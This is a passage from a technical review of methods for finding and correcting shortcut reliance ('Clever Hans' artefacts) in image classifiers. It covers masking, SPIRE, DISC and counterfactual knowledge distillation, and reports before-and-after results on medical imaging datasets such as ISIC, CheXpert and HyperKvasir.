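Masking the background in training images does not teach a network to ignore backgrounds, because the network never sees one. In the linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, masking sets the artefact x₂ to 0 in every training image. The classification loss then does not depend on w₂, so gradient descent on that loss leaves w₂ unchanged. If the developer is fine-tuning a model that already relies on the artefact, the model will still rely on it when classifying unmasked images. Developers therefore have to mask every image the model will classify, or fill the training backgrounds with something that varies,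 so that shrinking w₂ reduces the loss.

Masks also leave in place any artefact that belongs to the object itself, such as its size. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) used microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries. A primordial follicle has a single ring of granulosa cells and a growing follicle has more, but growing follicles are usually larger too. The researchers trained a classifier on images with the tissue around each follicle blacked out. Counterfactual images indicated that the classifier relied on size, because enlarging a primordial follicle without adding cells changed the prediction to "growing". The black surround may even have made size easier to measure. A network that Delzer and Bender trained on masked follicles had an average group accuracy of 72.5% and a worst-group accuracy of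 48.1%.

### Balancing the artefact across classes

Another approach keeps the original images and adds altered copies until the artefact no longer predicts the label. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) did this for objects that appear together in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. A network trained on COCO recognised 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with a person, but only 41.2% in pictures without one. Hiding the people in pictures that contained both a person and a racket changed the prediction 63% of the time.

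The SPIRE method is designed to produce a training set in which people appear in half of the pictures with a racket and half of the pictures without one. The table gives an example of 200 pictures in which 90% of the pictures with a person also contain a racket. The middle column shows the effect of an earlier method, which copies each picture and removes either the racket or the person at random.

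| Picture contains | Original | Random removal | SPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 110 | 90 |

After random removal, a racket appears in 62% of the pictures with a person and 33% of those without, so the presence of a person still helps predict a racket. SPIRE makes four sets of about 40 altered copies each. It takes pictures with both objects and removes the person in one set and the racket in another. It takes pictures with neither and adds a person in the third set and a racket in the fourth.

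Using all four sets also avoids creating a new artefact. SPIRE removes an object by covering it with a grey box. If it covered only people, every picture with a box would contain a racket, and the network could learn to predict a racket from the box. Covering equal numbers of people and rackets makes the box uninformative.

Plumb and colleagues first tested 13 pairs of objects while varying how often each pair appeared together. For five pairs, the network lost little or no accuracy on balanced data even when the correlation was nearly perfect, so it had hardly relied on the second object. For the other eight, when the correlation was strong, SPIRE improved accuracy on balanced data more than five earlier methods did, including the input-gradient penalty and the contextual decomposition penalty.

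On the full COCO dataset, the researchers corrected 29 such patterns at once by retraining the last layer. Mean average precision on ordinary test images fell from 64.1% to 63.7%, and average precision on balanced data rose from 46.2% to 47.3%. The gap in detection between pictures with and without the second object narrowed by only 14%, so most of the reliance remained. SPIRE worked much better on telling runways from streets, a task in which the network relied on a single strong artefact, the presence of aeroplanes. Average precision rose from 48.9% to 83.2% on balanced data and fell from 95.0% to 92.8% on ordinary data. All of these tests used unaltered photographs, so a network could not score well by recognising grey boxes.

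The researchers also corrected a network's reliance on the coloured patches in the ISIC skin images. Average precision rose from 71.0% to 76.4% on balanced data and did not fall on ordinary data. But they had to create images of malignant lesions with patches for the balanced data, so that result depends partly on artificial images.

### Mixing in generated concepts

SPIRE usually needs outlines of the objects. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a bank of 224 concepts, such as "bed" or "stripes", with 200 pictures of each generated by Stable Diffusion. Its method, DISC, fits a CAV to each concept, then looks for concepts whose usefulness varies from one part of the training set to another.

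To do this, it clusters the images within each class and combines clusters from different classes into subsets. For each subset j, it computes M_j, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights for the class most associated with the concept. The score for a concept with CAV v is

S = variance over j of (v · M_j).

Suppose "bed" has a score of 0.8 in a subset of indoor pictures and 0 in a subset of outdoor pictures, while a cat's shape has a score of 0.5 in both. The variance is 0.16 for the bed and 0 for the shape, so DISC treats the bed as an artefact. It then blends pictures of beds into pictures of dogs by taking a weighted average of the two, and keeps the label "dog". DISC recalculates the scores throughout training, because suppressing one artefact can make a network rely more on another.

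On MetaShift, which contains cat and dog photographs with different surroundings, DISC raised worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 73.5% and average accuracy from 72.9% to 75.5%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.8%. The researchers also gave the small groups extra weight on Waterbirds, so the generated images do not account for all of the improvement. On skin images with seven artefacts, AUC rose from 36.4% to 55.1%, the best result of the 13 methods they compared, but random ranking would score 50%.

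The bank does not have to contain the exact artefact. It had no rulers, for example, but "stripes" served as a substitute. When Wu and colleagues removed "bamboo" and "forest" from the bank, DISC picked related concepts such as "canopy", and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by only 0.9 points. However, the method cannot identify the bed as an artefact if every cat in the training set is on one.

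### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

In 2023, Bender, Anders and colleagues introduced counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which uses a classifier's mistakes to determine which images to add to the training data. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) develops the method further. CFKD requires a trained classifier, an image generator and a teacher, which can be a person or another model.

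Take a photograph of a smiling person with a bold watermark. In Delzer and Bender's training set, 392 smiling faces have a bold watermark and only 8 have a faint one, and the network relies on the watermark. The procedure is as follows:

1. The network classifies the photograph as "smiling", so the program chooses "not smiling" as the target.
2. The generator alters the photograph until the network's prediction changes. Fading the watermark is enough, and the mouth stays the same.
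3. The teacher compares the two pictures and judges that the person is still smiling. This makes the altered picture a false counterfactual, meaning that the prediction changed but the true class did not.
4. The altered picture keeps the label "smiling" and joins the training set as the ninth smiling face with a faint watermark.
5. After processing the other images in the same way, the developer fine-tunes the network on the larger set and can then repeat the whole procedure.

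If the generator had changed the mouth instead, the picture would be a true counterfactual. The 2023 version also adds true counterfactuals, with the new label, but Delzer and Bender discard them because they usually belong to groups that are already large.

The teacher only has to recognise a smile. Nobody has to draw a mask, label which images have the watermark or know in advance that it is an artefact.

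### How the generator changes an image

In the 2025 tests, the generator is a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy images into realistic ones by removing the noise in many small steps. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, describe the search. The program adds noise ε to the current image z, lets the diffusion model D clean it, and calculates the classifier's score for the original class. It then changes the image slightly to lower that score:

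z ← z − γ∇f̂(D(z + ε)),

where γ is the step size and the gradient is with respect to the image. Because the gradient passes through the diffusion model, it mostly loses changes that would make the picture unrealistic. The search stops when the original classifier's prediction changes.

The score comes from f̂, a copy of the classifier that the researchers train to give the same answers with smoother gradients. Without it, the search can get stuck or find a tiny quirk that reveals little about the classifier's general behaviour. After each step, the program restores parts of the original image, so that the final picture differs from it in only a few features. When the program makes a second counterfactual from the same photograph, it blocks the changes it made the first time. If fading the watermark worked before, the search has to find another feature, which could reveal a second artefact.

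### When there are no exceptions

Methods that balance the groups give more weight to the few images in which artefact and label disagree, so they can't help when there are none. CFKD can still work in that case because it generates such images.

The earlier linear model shows why. The artefact x₂ equals the label in every image and the object feature x₁ is noisy, so ordinary training uses only the artefact, with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The generator can change the model's prediction only by reversing x₂. The teacher keeps the old label for the changed image and so, like a mask, supplies information that the original labels lack. Adding one such copy of every image makes x₂ equal to the label in half the images and its opposite in the other half, so x₂ no longer predicts the label. The best weights are now w₁ = 1/2 and w₂ = 0, which a gradient penalty only approaches.

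Bender and colleagues tested this case in 2023 with classifiers that recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The artefact was a copyright tag, a brightness shift or a colour shift. When it matched the label in every training image, accuracy on balanced test images fell as low as 50%, the same as guessing. CFKD raised accuracy substantially for all three artefacts, towards the 91% that a network trained on unbiased data achieved, in up to 12 rounds of 500 images. The generator was a normalising flow, an older type. It kept altering each image until the classifier was 80% confident in the new class, because training on images right at the decision boundary barely moves the boundary.

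Ordinary validation accuracy cannot show which round produced the best model, since the validation images contain the same artefact. The researchers therefore use feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals made from validation images that the teacher accepts as true:

feedback accuracy = true counterfactuals / all counterfactuals.

If the generator changes the hair in 150 of 200 pictures and only the tag in the other 50, feedback accuracy is 75%. In the test with a brightness shift, feedback accuracy rose with accuracy on balanced images, while validation accuracy fell. But feedback accuracy depends on the same generator and teacher as the correction. If the generator never alters an artefact, a model can rely on that artefact and still score 100%.

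### Results on five datasets

The 2025 paper compares CFKD with five other corrections on an 18-layer network. DiffAug makes random changes with the same diffusion model but without a teacher. GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss, and deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. The other two, projection and the penalty along v, are from the ClArC family. The first four datasets had 1,000 images each, and the artefact matched the label in about 98% of the images. The table gives average group accuracy in per cent.

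| Images (artefact) | No correction | DiffAug | GroupDRO | DFR | Projection | Penalty along v | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiles (watermark) | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumour tissue (hospital colour) | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
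| Follicles (size) | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first on four datasets and second on tumour tissue, even though the methods that need group labels received perfect ones. On squares and smiles, it also worked when there were no exceptions. The gain was smaller for a network built on UNI, a large model already trained on tissue images. With UNI's own layers fixed, accuracy on tumour tissue rose from 70.6% to 75.2%.

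Accuracy is low for some groups despite these averages. Delzer and Bender, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, published a comparison in 2026 that repeats the averages and ranks CFKD first overall, but reports a worst-group accuracy of 51.2% for smiles and 45.9% for tumour tissue. It also lists the uncorrected follicle network at 72.5% instead of 65.9%, which would reduce the gain there from 18 points to about 11.

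Part of CFKD's improvement may be unrelated to the artefact, since it also raised accuracy when the artefact did not correlate with the label. Bender and colleagues think the teacher passed on knowledge about other, unknown artefacts. In most of the tests the teacher was a network trained on additional, unbiased images, so it could have improved the model in other ways too. No other method in the table had access to that network. A developer with enough unbiased images to train such a teacher could train the classifier on them instead.

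### What the method depends on

Human teachers are the realistic case, but the evidence for them is more limited. On the squares, a person, an unbiased network and a program that checked changes against a mask all improved the model, and the network improved it most. A teacher that answered at random reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. In the 2023 test with a brightness shift, a person did about as well as the unbiased network. A person also judged 100 follicle pictures in each of three rounds, after which the generator tended to change the granulosa cells instead of the size. That study had no unbiased follicle images to confirm the improvement.

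People can probably judge a smile reliably, but judging tissue requires a specialist, and there may be thousands of pictures. Delzer and Bender, for example, made four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images. In the 2023 paper, an expert can also judge whole clusters of similar changes at once, as in SpRAy, to save work.

The generator learns from the same biased images as the classifier. If smiles and bold watermarks almost always appear together in those images, the generator may learn to change them together. It would then turn a smiling face with a bold watermark into an unsmiling face with a faint one. The teacher would accept this as a true counterfactual, and the classifier's reliance on the watermark would go unnoticed. Bender and colleagues chose their generator partly because other generators make such paired changes.

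The choice of generator matters a great deal. On tumour tissue, their generator raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, whereas one alternative left it unchanged and two others lowered it to 48.4% and 50.8%. On smiles, one alternative did almost as well as theirs, reaching 79.4%. Even the best generator did not help on a version of the tissue data where only one class had a strong link to the hospital's colour. Delzer and Bender found no change in average group accuracy there, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

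CFKD also needed the most computation of any method in their comparison. A developer has to train the diffusion model and the smoother copy of the classifier, then run the search for every image. Making K counterfactuals, with T steps for each, takes up to K × T forward and backward passes through the diffusion model. Delzer and Bender ran only one round because of this computation and because further rounds usually add little.

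All of these tests had two classes, so each image had only one possible target. With 1,000 classes, each image would have 999 possible targets. A developer could try only the most likely ones, but might then miss an artefact that matters for another pair of classes.

### Masking the regions that decide a prediction

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, use neither a teacher nor an image generator, and their method works with 1,000 classes. They want a model to use more of the evidence in a picture. For example, a network may recognise a goose only by its head and fail when the head is out of view.

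During training, given a picture of a goose, the method randomly picks one of the most likely wrong classes, such as "coot". It divides the picture into regions and selects them one at a time, each time adding the region whose removal most shifts the prediction from "goose" to "coot". It then fills the selected regions with a mixture of blurred, low-detail and average-coloured versions of the picture. The method adds the altered picture to the training set, labelled "goose", if the network still predicts "goose" but with a smaller lead over the next most likely class.

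The researchers trained three networks on ImageNet and also tested them on artistic renditions and sketches of the same kinds of objects. They trained only a final classification layer for CLIP, a network originally trained to match pictures with captions. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after adding the method.

| Network | ImageNet | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.4 → 77.1 | 31.6 → 49.7 | 33.9 → 38.0 |
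| Vision transformer | 79.0 → 81.5 | 37.1 → 40.8 | 25.1 → 26.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.0 → 78.9 | 36.8 → 38.4 | 25.7 → 26.8 |

Two earlier methods that use heat maps to guide training changed these accuracies by no more than 0.3 points. Training with the new method took 1.54 times as long as ordinary training.

For CLIP, most of the improvement came from how the method fills the regions. The search for regions alone raised accuracy on renditions from 31.6% to 34.8%, and the mixed filling raised it to 49.7%. Chen and colleagues did not try the same filling on random regions, so it is unclear how much the explanation contributed to the larger gain.

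They also did not test whether the method reduces reliance on a known artefact. Without a teacher, the method treats a watermark and a goose's head alike, and trains the network to classify images without either. It may also miss the worst shortcuts, because if a network relies entirely on a watermark and blurring it changes the prediction, the picture fails the final check and is not added to the training set.

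## Before-and-after tests on medical images

Most tests of correction on medical images follow the same plan. Researchers start with a classifier trained on images in which an artefact is associated with one diagnosis, either because the collection already had that pattern or because they inserted the artefact. They measure clean accuracy and artefact accuracy, correct the classifier, and measure both again on the same test images. Many also measure how sensitive the classifier still is to the artefact, using measures such as the share of heat-map relevance that falls on it or the slope of the output along its CAV. A good correction brings artefact accuracy close to clean accuracy without lowering clean accuracy.

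The comparison is well controlled because the test images stay the same before and after the correction. Careful researchers also fine-tune an uncorrected copy of the network for just as long, so that extra training can't explain an improvement. The weakness is that the testers already know the artefact, and they use that knowledge to produce the labels or masks for the correction and to design the altered test images. A high score therefore doesn't show that a developer would have found the artefact, or that the network has no other shortcuts.

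### A full cycle of finding, correcting and re-testing

*Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) combined the separate steps into a cycle. The developer finds an artefact by clustering relevance scores or inspecting neurons, uses a CAV to locate it in each image, corrects the network, tests it and repeats the cycle.

In the controlled part of the study, the researchers inserted the words "Clever Hans" at a random size, position and angle into 10% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, which has eight classes. They did the same to half of the X-rays of the youngest children in a collection of 12,611 hand X-rays, where the task was to sort the children into five age bands. They then fine-tuned only the last layers of each network, with and without a correction.

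Their version of the input-gradient penalty was

|∇f| · M / (‖∇f‖ ‖M‖),

where |∇f| lists the sizes of the gradients and M is the mask. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor does not lower this penalty, so the network has to shift its sensitivity away from the text. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on unaltered test images, then accuracy with the text in every image, in per cent.

| Correction | Skin, VGG-16 | Skin, ResNet-18 | Skin, EfficientNet-B0 | Hands, VGG-16 | Hands, ResNet-18 | Hands, EfficientNet-B0 |
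|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 19.1 | 89.5 / 35.6 | 90.8 / 30.2 | 80.3 / 13.6 | 79.2 / 64.9 | 81.4 / 60.3 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 85.4 / 32.4 | 84.8 / 75.7 | 89.8 / 65.9 | 80.7 / 58.5 | 78.5 / 68.0 | 81.6 / 65.5 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 86.9 / 18.9 | 87.9 / 59.4 | – | 80.8 / 23.4 | 76.4 / 64.0 | – |
| Projection | 85.4 / 19.1 | 89.1 / 34.4 | 90.5 / 29.8 | 58.8 / 25.0 | 79.1 / 66.5 | 81.3 / 61.1 |
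| Augmentation | 88.9 / 21.0 | 88.9 / 45.3 | 87.3 / 79.4 | 81.8 / 64.7 | 76.1 / 67.6 | 77.0 / 64.9 |

The input-gradient penalty raised accuracy on the altered images in all six tests, by 3 to 45 points. Augmentation gave the two largest gains, 49 points for EfficientNet-B0 on skin and 51 for VGG-16 on hands, but did little for VGG-16 on skin. Projection helped little, and its one sizeable gain, 11 points, came with a loss of more than 21 points on unaltered images.

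No method got VGG-16 above 32.4% on skin images with the text. The researchers suggest that the network responded too strongly to the text for fine-tuning of the last layers to teach it an alternative.

### Three kinds of image and three architectures

In 2025, Pahde and colleagues extended the tests to other kinds of images and larger networks. They added a black circle to 20% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, and a timestamp to 10% of the images showing disease in HyperKvasir, a collection of 10,662 endoscopy images of the digestive tract. In a set of 28,878 chest X-rays from CheXpert, they brightened 10% of those showing cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).

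The uncorrected networks treated the artefact as a sign of disease. VGG-16 normally labelled 4% of non-melanoma skin lesions as melanoma, but 88% when the images had a black circle. A vision transformer labelled 12% of X-rays from patients without cardiomegaly as showing it, and 97% after the researchers brightened the images.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by artefact accuracy, in per cent. The input-gradient penalty has no results for brightness because no mask can isolate brightness.

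| Network | Correction | Skin, black circle | Digestive tract, timestamp | Chest, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 85 / 25 | 97 / 67 | 83 / 53 |
| VGG-16 | Input-gradient penalty | 82 / 73 | 97 / 96 | – |
| VGG-16 | Penalty along the CAV | 82 / 64 | 96 / 95 | 83 / 82 |
| VGG-16 | Projection | 42 / 58 | 78 / 88 | 77 / 78 |
| VGG-16 | Reactive projection | 84 / 59 | 97 / 89 | 83 / 78 |
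| ResNet-50 | None | 87 / 28 | 97 / 62 | 81 / 44 |
| ResNet-50 | Input-gradient penalty | 84 / 51 | 97 / 82 | – |
| ResNet-50 | Penalty along the CAV | 86 / 76 | 97 / 96 | 82 / 79 |
| ResNet-50 | Projection | 82 / 59 | 83 / 92 | 72 / 76 |
| ResNet-50 | Reactive projection | 87 / 60 | 97 / 92 | 81 / 76 |
| Vision transformer | None | 81 / 27 | 93 / 42 | 80 / 25 |
| Vision transformer | Input-gradient penalty | 77 / 59 | 92 / 54 | – |
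| Vision transformer | Penalty along the CAV | 81 / 31 | 93 / 42 | 80 / 31 |
| Vision transformer | Projection | 81 / 30 | 93 / 43 | 80 / 32 |
| Vision transformer | Reactive projection | 81 / 30 | 93 / 42 | 80 / 32 |

In the two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the penalty along the CAV raised artefact accuracy by 28 to 48 points and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3 points. For the timestamp and brightness artefacts, it almost closed the gap between the two accuracies. The input-gradient penalty did better than the CAV penalty in VGG-16 but clearly worse in ResNet-50.

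Plain projection also raised artefact accuracy in these two networks, but it lowered clean accuracy every time. In VGG-16, clean accuracy on skin images fell from 85% to 42%, and the network then did better on images with the black circle than on images without it. The reactive version avoided nearly all of this loss of clean accuracy. It had about the same artefact accuracy as plain projection, which was only about 60% on skin images.

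The vision transformer was much harder to correct. Three of the four methods raised its artefact accuracy by 7 points or less. The penalty along the CAV reduced the measured slope to 0.00 on all three collections, yet the artefacts still caused most of the errors they had caused before. Only the input-gradient penalty helped substantially, and it still left a gap of 38 points on the endoscopy images.

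After the penalty along the CAV, both convolutional networks had clean accuracy within 2 points of that of reference networks the researchers trained without the inserted artefacts. The penalty therefore seems to have done little harm to the features that matter for diagnosis. The researchers did not report how the reference networks performed on images with the artefacts, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap on skin images comes from reliance on the circle and how much from the circle hiding part of the picture.

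These tests are also easier than some real cases, because four-fifths of the melanoma images had no circle, so the networks had to learn other signs of melanoma anyway.

The study also tested whether automatic masks can replace exact ones. In VGG-16, the input-gradient penalty worked almost equally well with either kind, giving 73% artefact accuracy on skin images with both. The automatic masks covered little more than the circle's border, but that was the part the network used. In ResNet-50, automatic masks were less effective, giving 43% on skin images compared with 51% for exact masks.

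A further test, on electrocardiograms, shows that overall accuracy can hide a shortcut. A burst of constant signal lowered accuracy only from 96% to 94%, but the network wrongly diagnosed one heart condition, left ventricular hypertrophy, in 43% of the recordings from patients without it. Projection cut this rate to 2%, the penalty along the CAV to 9%, and the input-gradient penalty to 32%. In this test, projection did not lower accuracy on clean recordings.

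### Artefacts that were already in the data

Natural artefacts vary more in appearance and often correlate less strongly with the diagnosis than inserted artefacts, which are easy to label and always occur with the chosen class. In the 2023 study, Pahde and colleagues corrected networks for plasters, which appear beside harmless moles in ISIC2019, and for the letter L in hand X-rays. Radiologists place a lead letter beside the hand to mark it as left or right. The collection scales all hands to a similar size, so the letter looks larger beside a young child's hand, and its size can indicate the child's age.

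The researchers cut plasters and letters out of some images and pasted them onto test images. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original test images, some of which already contain plasters or letters, and then with the artefact pasted on.

| Artefact and network | No correction | Input-gradient penalty | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster, VGG-16 | 80.1 / 71.5 | 78.0 / 74.4 | 78.4 / 73.1 |
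| Plaster, ResNet-18 | 83.3 / 76.8 | 83.4 / 77.1 | 81.1 / 76.2 |
| Plaster, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.4 / 80.1 | 84.6 / 80.1 | 84.9 / 80.1 |
| Letter L, VGG-16 | 78.6 / 62.2 | 78.5 / 65.7 | 78.1 / 64.2 |
| Letter L, ResNet-18 | 75.9 / 66.6 | 75.6 / 68.9 | 76.1 / 74.4 |
| Letter L, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.1 / 73.6 | 78.0 / 74.3 | 77.7 / 72.9 |

These gains are much smaller than those for inserted text. The largest gain for plasters was 2.9 points, in VGG-16, and the same correction lowered performance on the original images by 2.1 points. Augmentation almost closed the gap for the letter L in ResNet-18, but not in the other two networks.

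The researchers also corrected VGG-16 for skin markers, plasters and rulers one after another, keeping the earlier penalties in place so the network would not relearn the old shortcuts. Accuracy on images with pasted artefacts rose from 71.8% to 72.4% for markers, from 71.5% to 74.5% for plasters and from 68.7% to 71.8% for rulers. Accuracy on the original images fell slightly, from 80.1% to 79.9%. The researchers saw no new shortcuts but warn that some could appear if a correction retrained more of the network.

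A pasted plaster can cover part of the mole, which may explain some of the remaining gap. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) controlled for this problem. They pasted coloured patches from benign ISIC images onto malignant ones, a combination that Rieger and colleagues had not tested, and discarded any image in which the patch overlapped the lesion. This left 361 test images.

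The researchers corrected the training images with an inpainting network, which fills a hole in a picture with plausible content. They used it to replace every patch with artificial skin, then trained a new VGG-16 classifier on the edited images.

| Test images | Correct, original classifier | Correct, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with their own patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch replaced with skin | 78.8% | 99.3% |
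| Malignant, without a patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, with a pasted patch | 19.1% | 51.2% |

When a patch was pasted beside the lesion, the original classifier missed four out of five malignant lesions, and the retrained classifier still missed almost half. As a control, the researchers filled the area under each patch with artificial skin instead. This caused no comparable rise in missed lesions, so the patches were responsible, not the loss of what they covered.

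As with blacked-out backgrounds, the patches were new to the retrained classifier, so it had not learned to ignore them. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar patches made its predictions unreliable. But an unfamiliar object could push predictions either way, and the patches lowered the predicted probability of malignancy in 93% of the images. The classifier may still have associated patches with benign lesions, perhaps because the inpainting left traces that it could use. The researchers considered whether inpainted skin had become a new artefact, but found little evidence for it.

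On the full, unaltered test set, retraining lowered the share of malignant lesions that the classifier detected from 90.2% to 86.8% and raised the share of benign lesions it recognised from 75.0% to 77.5%. A clinic might not accept that trade-off, since a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a similar problem in a newer model that takes both images and text. The model uses the blue and purple ink with which dermatologists mark lesions for biopsy as a shortcut for predicting malignancy. The researchers confirmed this by drawing ink on generated pictures of plain skin. These pictures contained no lesion, so the ink could not hide anything relevant, but the test cannot show how often ink would override the evidence from a real lesion.

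Evidence on correction is missing for other natural artefacts. Pacemakers are more common in X-rays that show cardiomegaly, and insertion tubes appear mostly in endoscopy images without disease. Pahde and colleagues used explanations to find both artefacts and located them in the images, but they report correction results only for the circle, the timestamp, the brightness and the burst of signal.

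### Real images of the rare combinations

All of the artefact accuracies above come from images that researchers altered. Real images of the rare combinations, such as a melanoma beside a plaster, would be a more convincing test, but a collection may contain few or none. Delzer and Bender's follicle collection is an exception, because many of its images break the usual link between size and stage.

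Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, used real images of skin lesions to test whether networks rely on artefacts. They labelled 2,594 images from ISIC and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection for dermatologists, by hand for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. They then divided images into "trap sets". For example, if rulers mostly appear with malignant lesions in the training images, they mostly appear with benign lesions in the test images, so a network that relies on rulers does badly on the test.

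Bissoto and colleagues used these sets to test a correction that uses artefact labels but no explanations. Extra classifiers learn to recognise the artefacts from the network's internal features, and training then changes those features so that the extra classifiers fail. The researchers found some results promising but concluded that current methods were not ready to solve the problem for skin lesions. Their conclusion applies directly only to this type of correction, and it predates most methods that use CAVs.

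Bissoto and colleagues also found that each of the seven artefacts had only a modest correlation with malignancy. Yet the same group had earlier found that networks could classify lesions far better than chance when a black box covered at least 70% of each image, including the lesion. The networks' AUC was 71.1%, compared with 86.3% for whole images. Bissoto and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Networks may combine many weak correlations into a strong one, or they may use differences between cameras and procedures that people cannot see. A method that corrects only for known artefacts, such as rulers or plasters, would leave most of the weak correlations and all of the unseen differences in place.

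Removing the background is a cruder correction, but nobody has to identify the artefact first. Bissoto and colleagues replaced everything outside the lesion with the average training image, in both training and test images. AUC with the black boxes fell from 71.1% to 59.8%, which shows that much of the information had come from the background. AUC for images without a box also fell, from 86.3% to 81.5%.

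Removing the background also lowered AUC on images from the Atlas, from 83.5% to 77.1%. If the earlier loss reflected only shortcuts specific to ISIC, removing the background should have helped on the Atlas, or at least done no harm. The surrounding skin may contain useful evidence, or both collections may share some artefacts. The lesion outlines for the Atlas were also less accurate, because a program drew them. *Skin Deep Unlearning* notes that removing the background does not help with artefacts on the lesion itself.

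### Other hospitals and clinical use

Images from another hospital can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to test for. *CAMEO* (2026) points out that shortcuts in skin-lesion classifiers may not show up in balanced tests on data from the same source, but appear as differences in performance between devices, clinics and skin tones.

A limited literature search found no study that used explanations to correct an already trained medical classifier and then tested it on images from a hospital that had not supplied training data. It also found no study that followed a corrected classifier in clinical use. The closest evidence comes from related methods.

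In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained networks to detect a collapsed lung in CheXpert images and tested them on MIMIC, a collection from another institution. They inserted an artefact into every training image that showed the disease. To prevent the main network from learning this shortcut, they trained another network on a separate set of clean images, a fifth of the original training data, and then made the main network match its predictions at several layers.

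| Artefact in the training images | AUC on MIMIC, ordinary training | AUC on MIMIC, guided training |
|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Square in a fixed position | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Square in a random position | 0.69 | 0.76 |

A network trained without any inserted artefact reached 0.74, so guided training recovered all or nearly all of the loss. The method prevents a shortcut during training instead of correcting one afterwards, and it does not use explanations. The MIMIC images apparently did not contain the inserted artefacts either, so the test shows that the networks had learned signs of disease that carried over to another institution, but not whether they would ignore the artefact if it appeared there.

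*Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (2022) reports a 14.8% improvement on clinical photographs from the Atlas after training that discouraged a network from using skin tone. This method does not use explanations. The origin of the photographs is unknown, but they seem to include many more people with darker skin than the training images do, so less reliance on skin tone is one plausible reason for the improvement.

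*Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) describes earlier work in which researchers isolated the lungs in chest X-rays before classifying them. Heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important. But performance still differed between the researchers' own data and outside data, which they attributed to bias in the datasets.

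## When the explanation improves but the behaviour does not

As the COVID-19 work shows, a map can look right to experts while the model still has problems. Penalties on explanations make this mismatch more likely because training then optimises the map itself. An improved map is therefore not enough to show that reliance has changed, and the model's output has to be tested separately.

### An early warning from chest X-rays

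*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) starts from the common assumption that a network which generalises well has attribution maps that highlight the right parts of the image. The researchers trained 18-layer networks on two X-ray tasks. The first task was to detect an enlarged heart. In the training set, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection and 10% from another, and the test set reversed these proportions. The two collections differed visibly near the edges of the images, so the mask was a circle that excluded the edges.

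In the second task, detecting pneumonia, the artefact was the view, meaning whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The view had the same 90% link with the disease, again reversed in the test set. The masks were boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

The researchers compared five corrections. Background shuffling scrambles the pixels outside the mask in every training image. Activation matching penalises the distance between the network's activations for the original image and its shuffled version. An adversarial method trains a second network to tell those two sets of activations apart, and trains the main network so that the second can't. Ross and colleagues' penalty and GradMask both penalise gradients outside the mask, but GradMask uses the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.

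The researchers scored each map by selecting as many of its top-ranked pixels as there were pixels in the mask, then dividing the area the selection shared with the mask by the combined area of the two. The table gives AUC on the reversed test set and this overlap for input-gradient maps, averaged over ten runs.

| Correction | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
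| None | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Background shuffling | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

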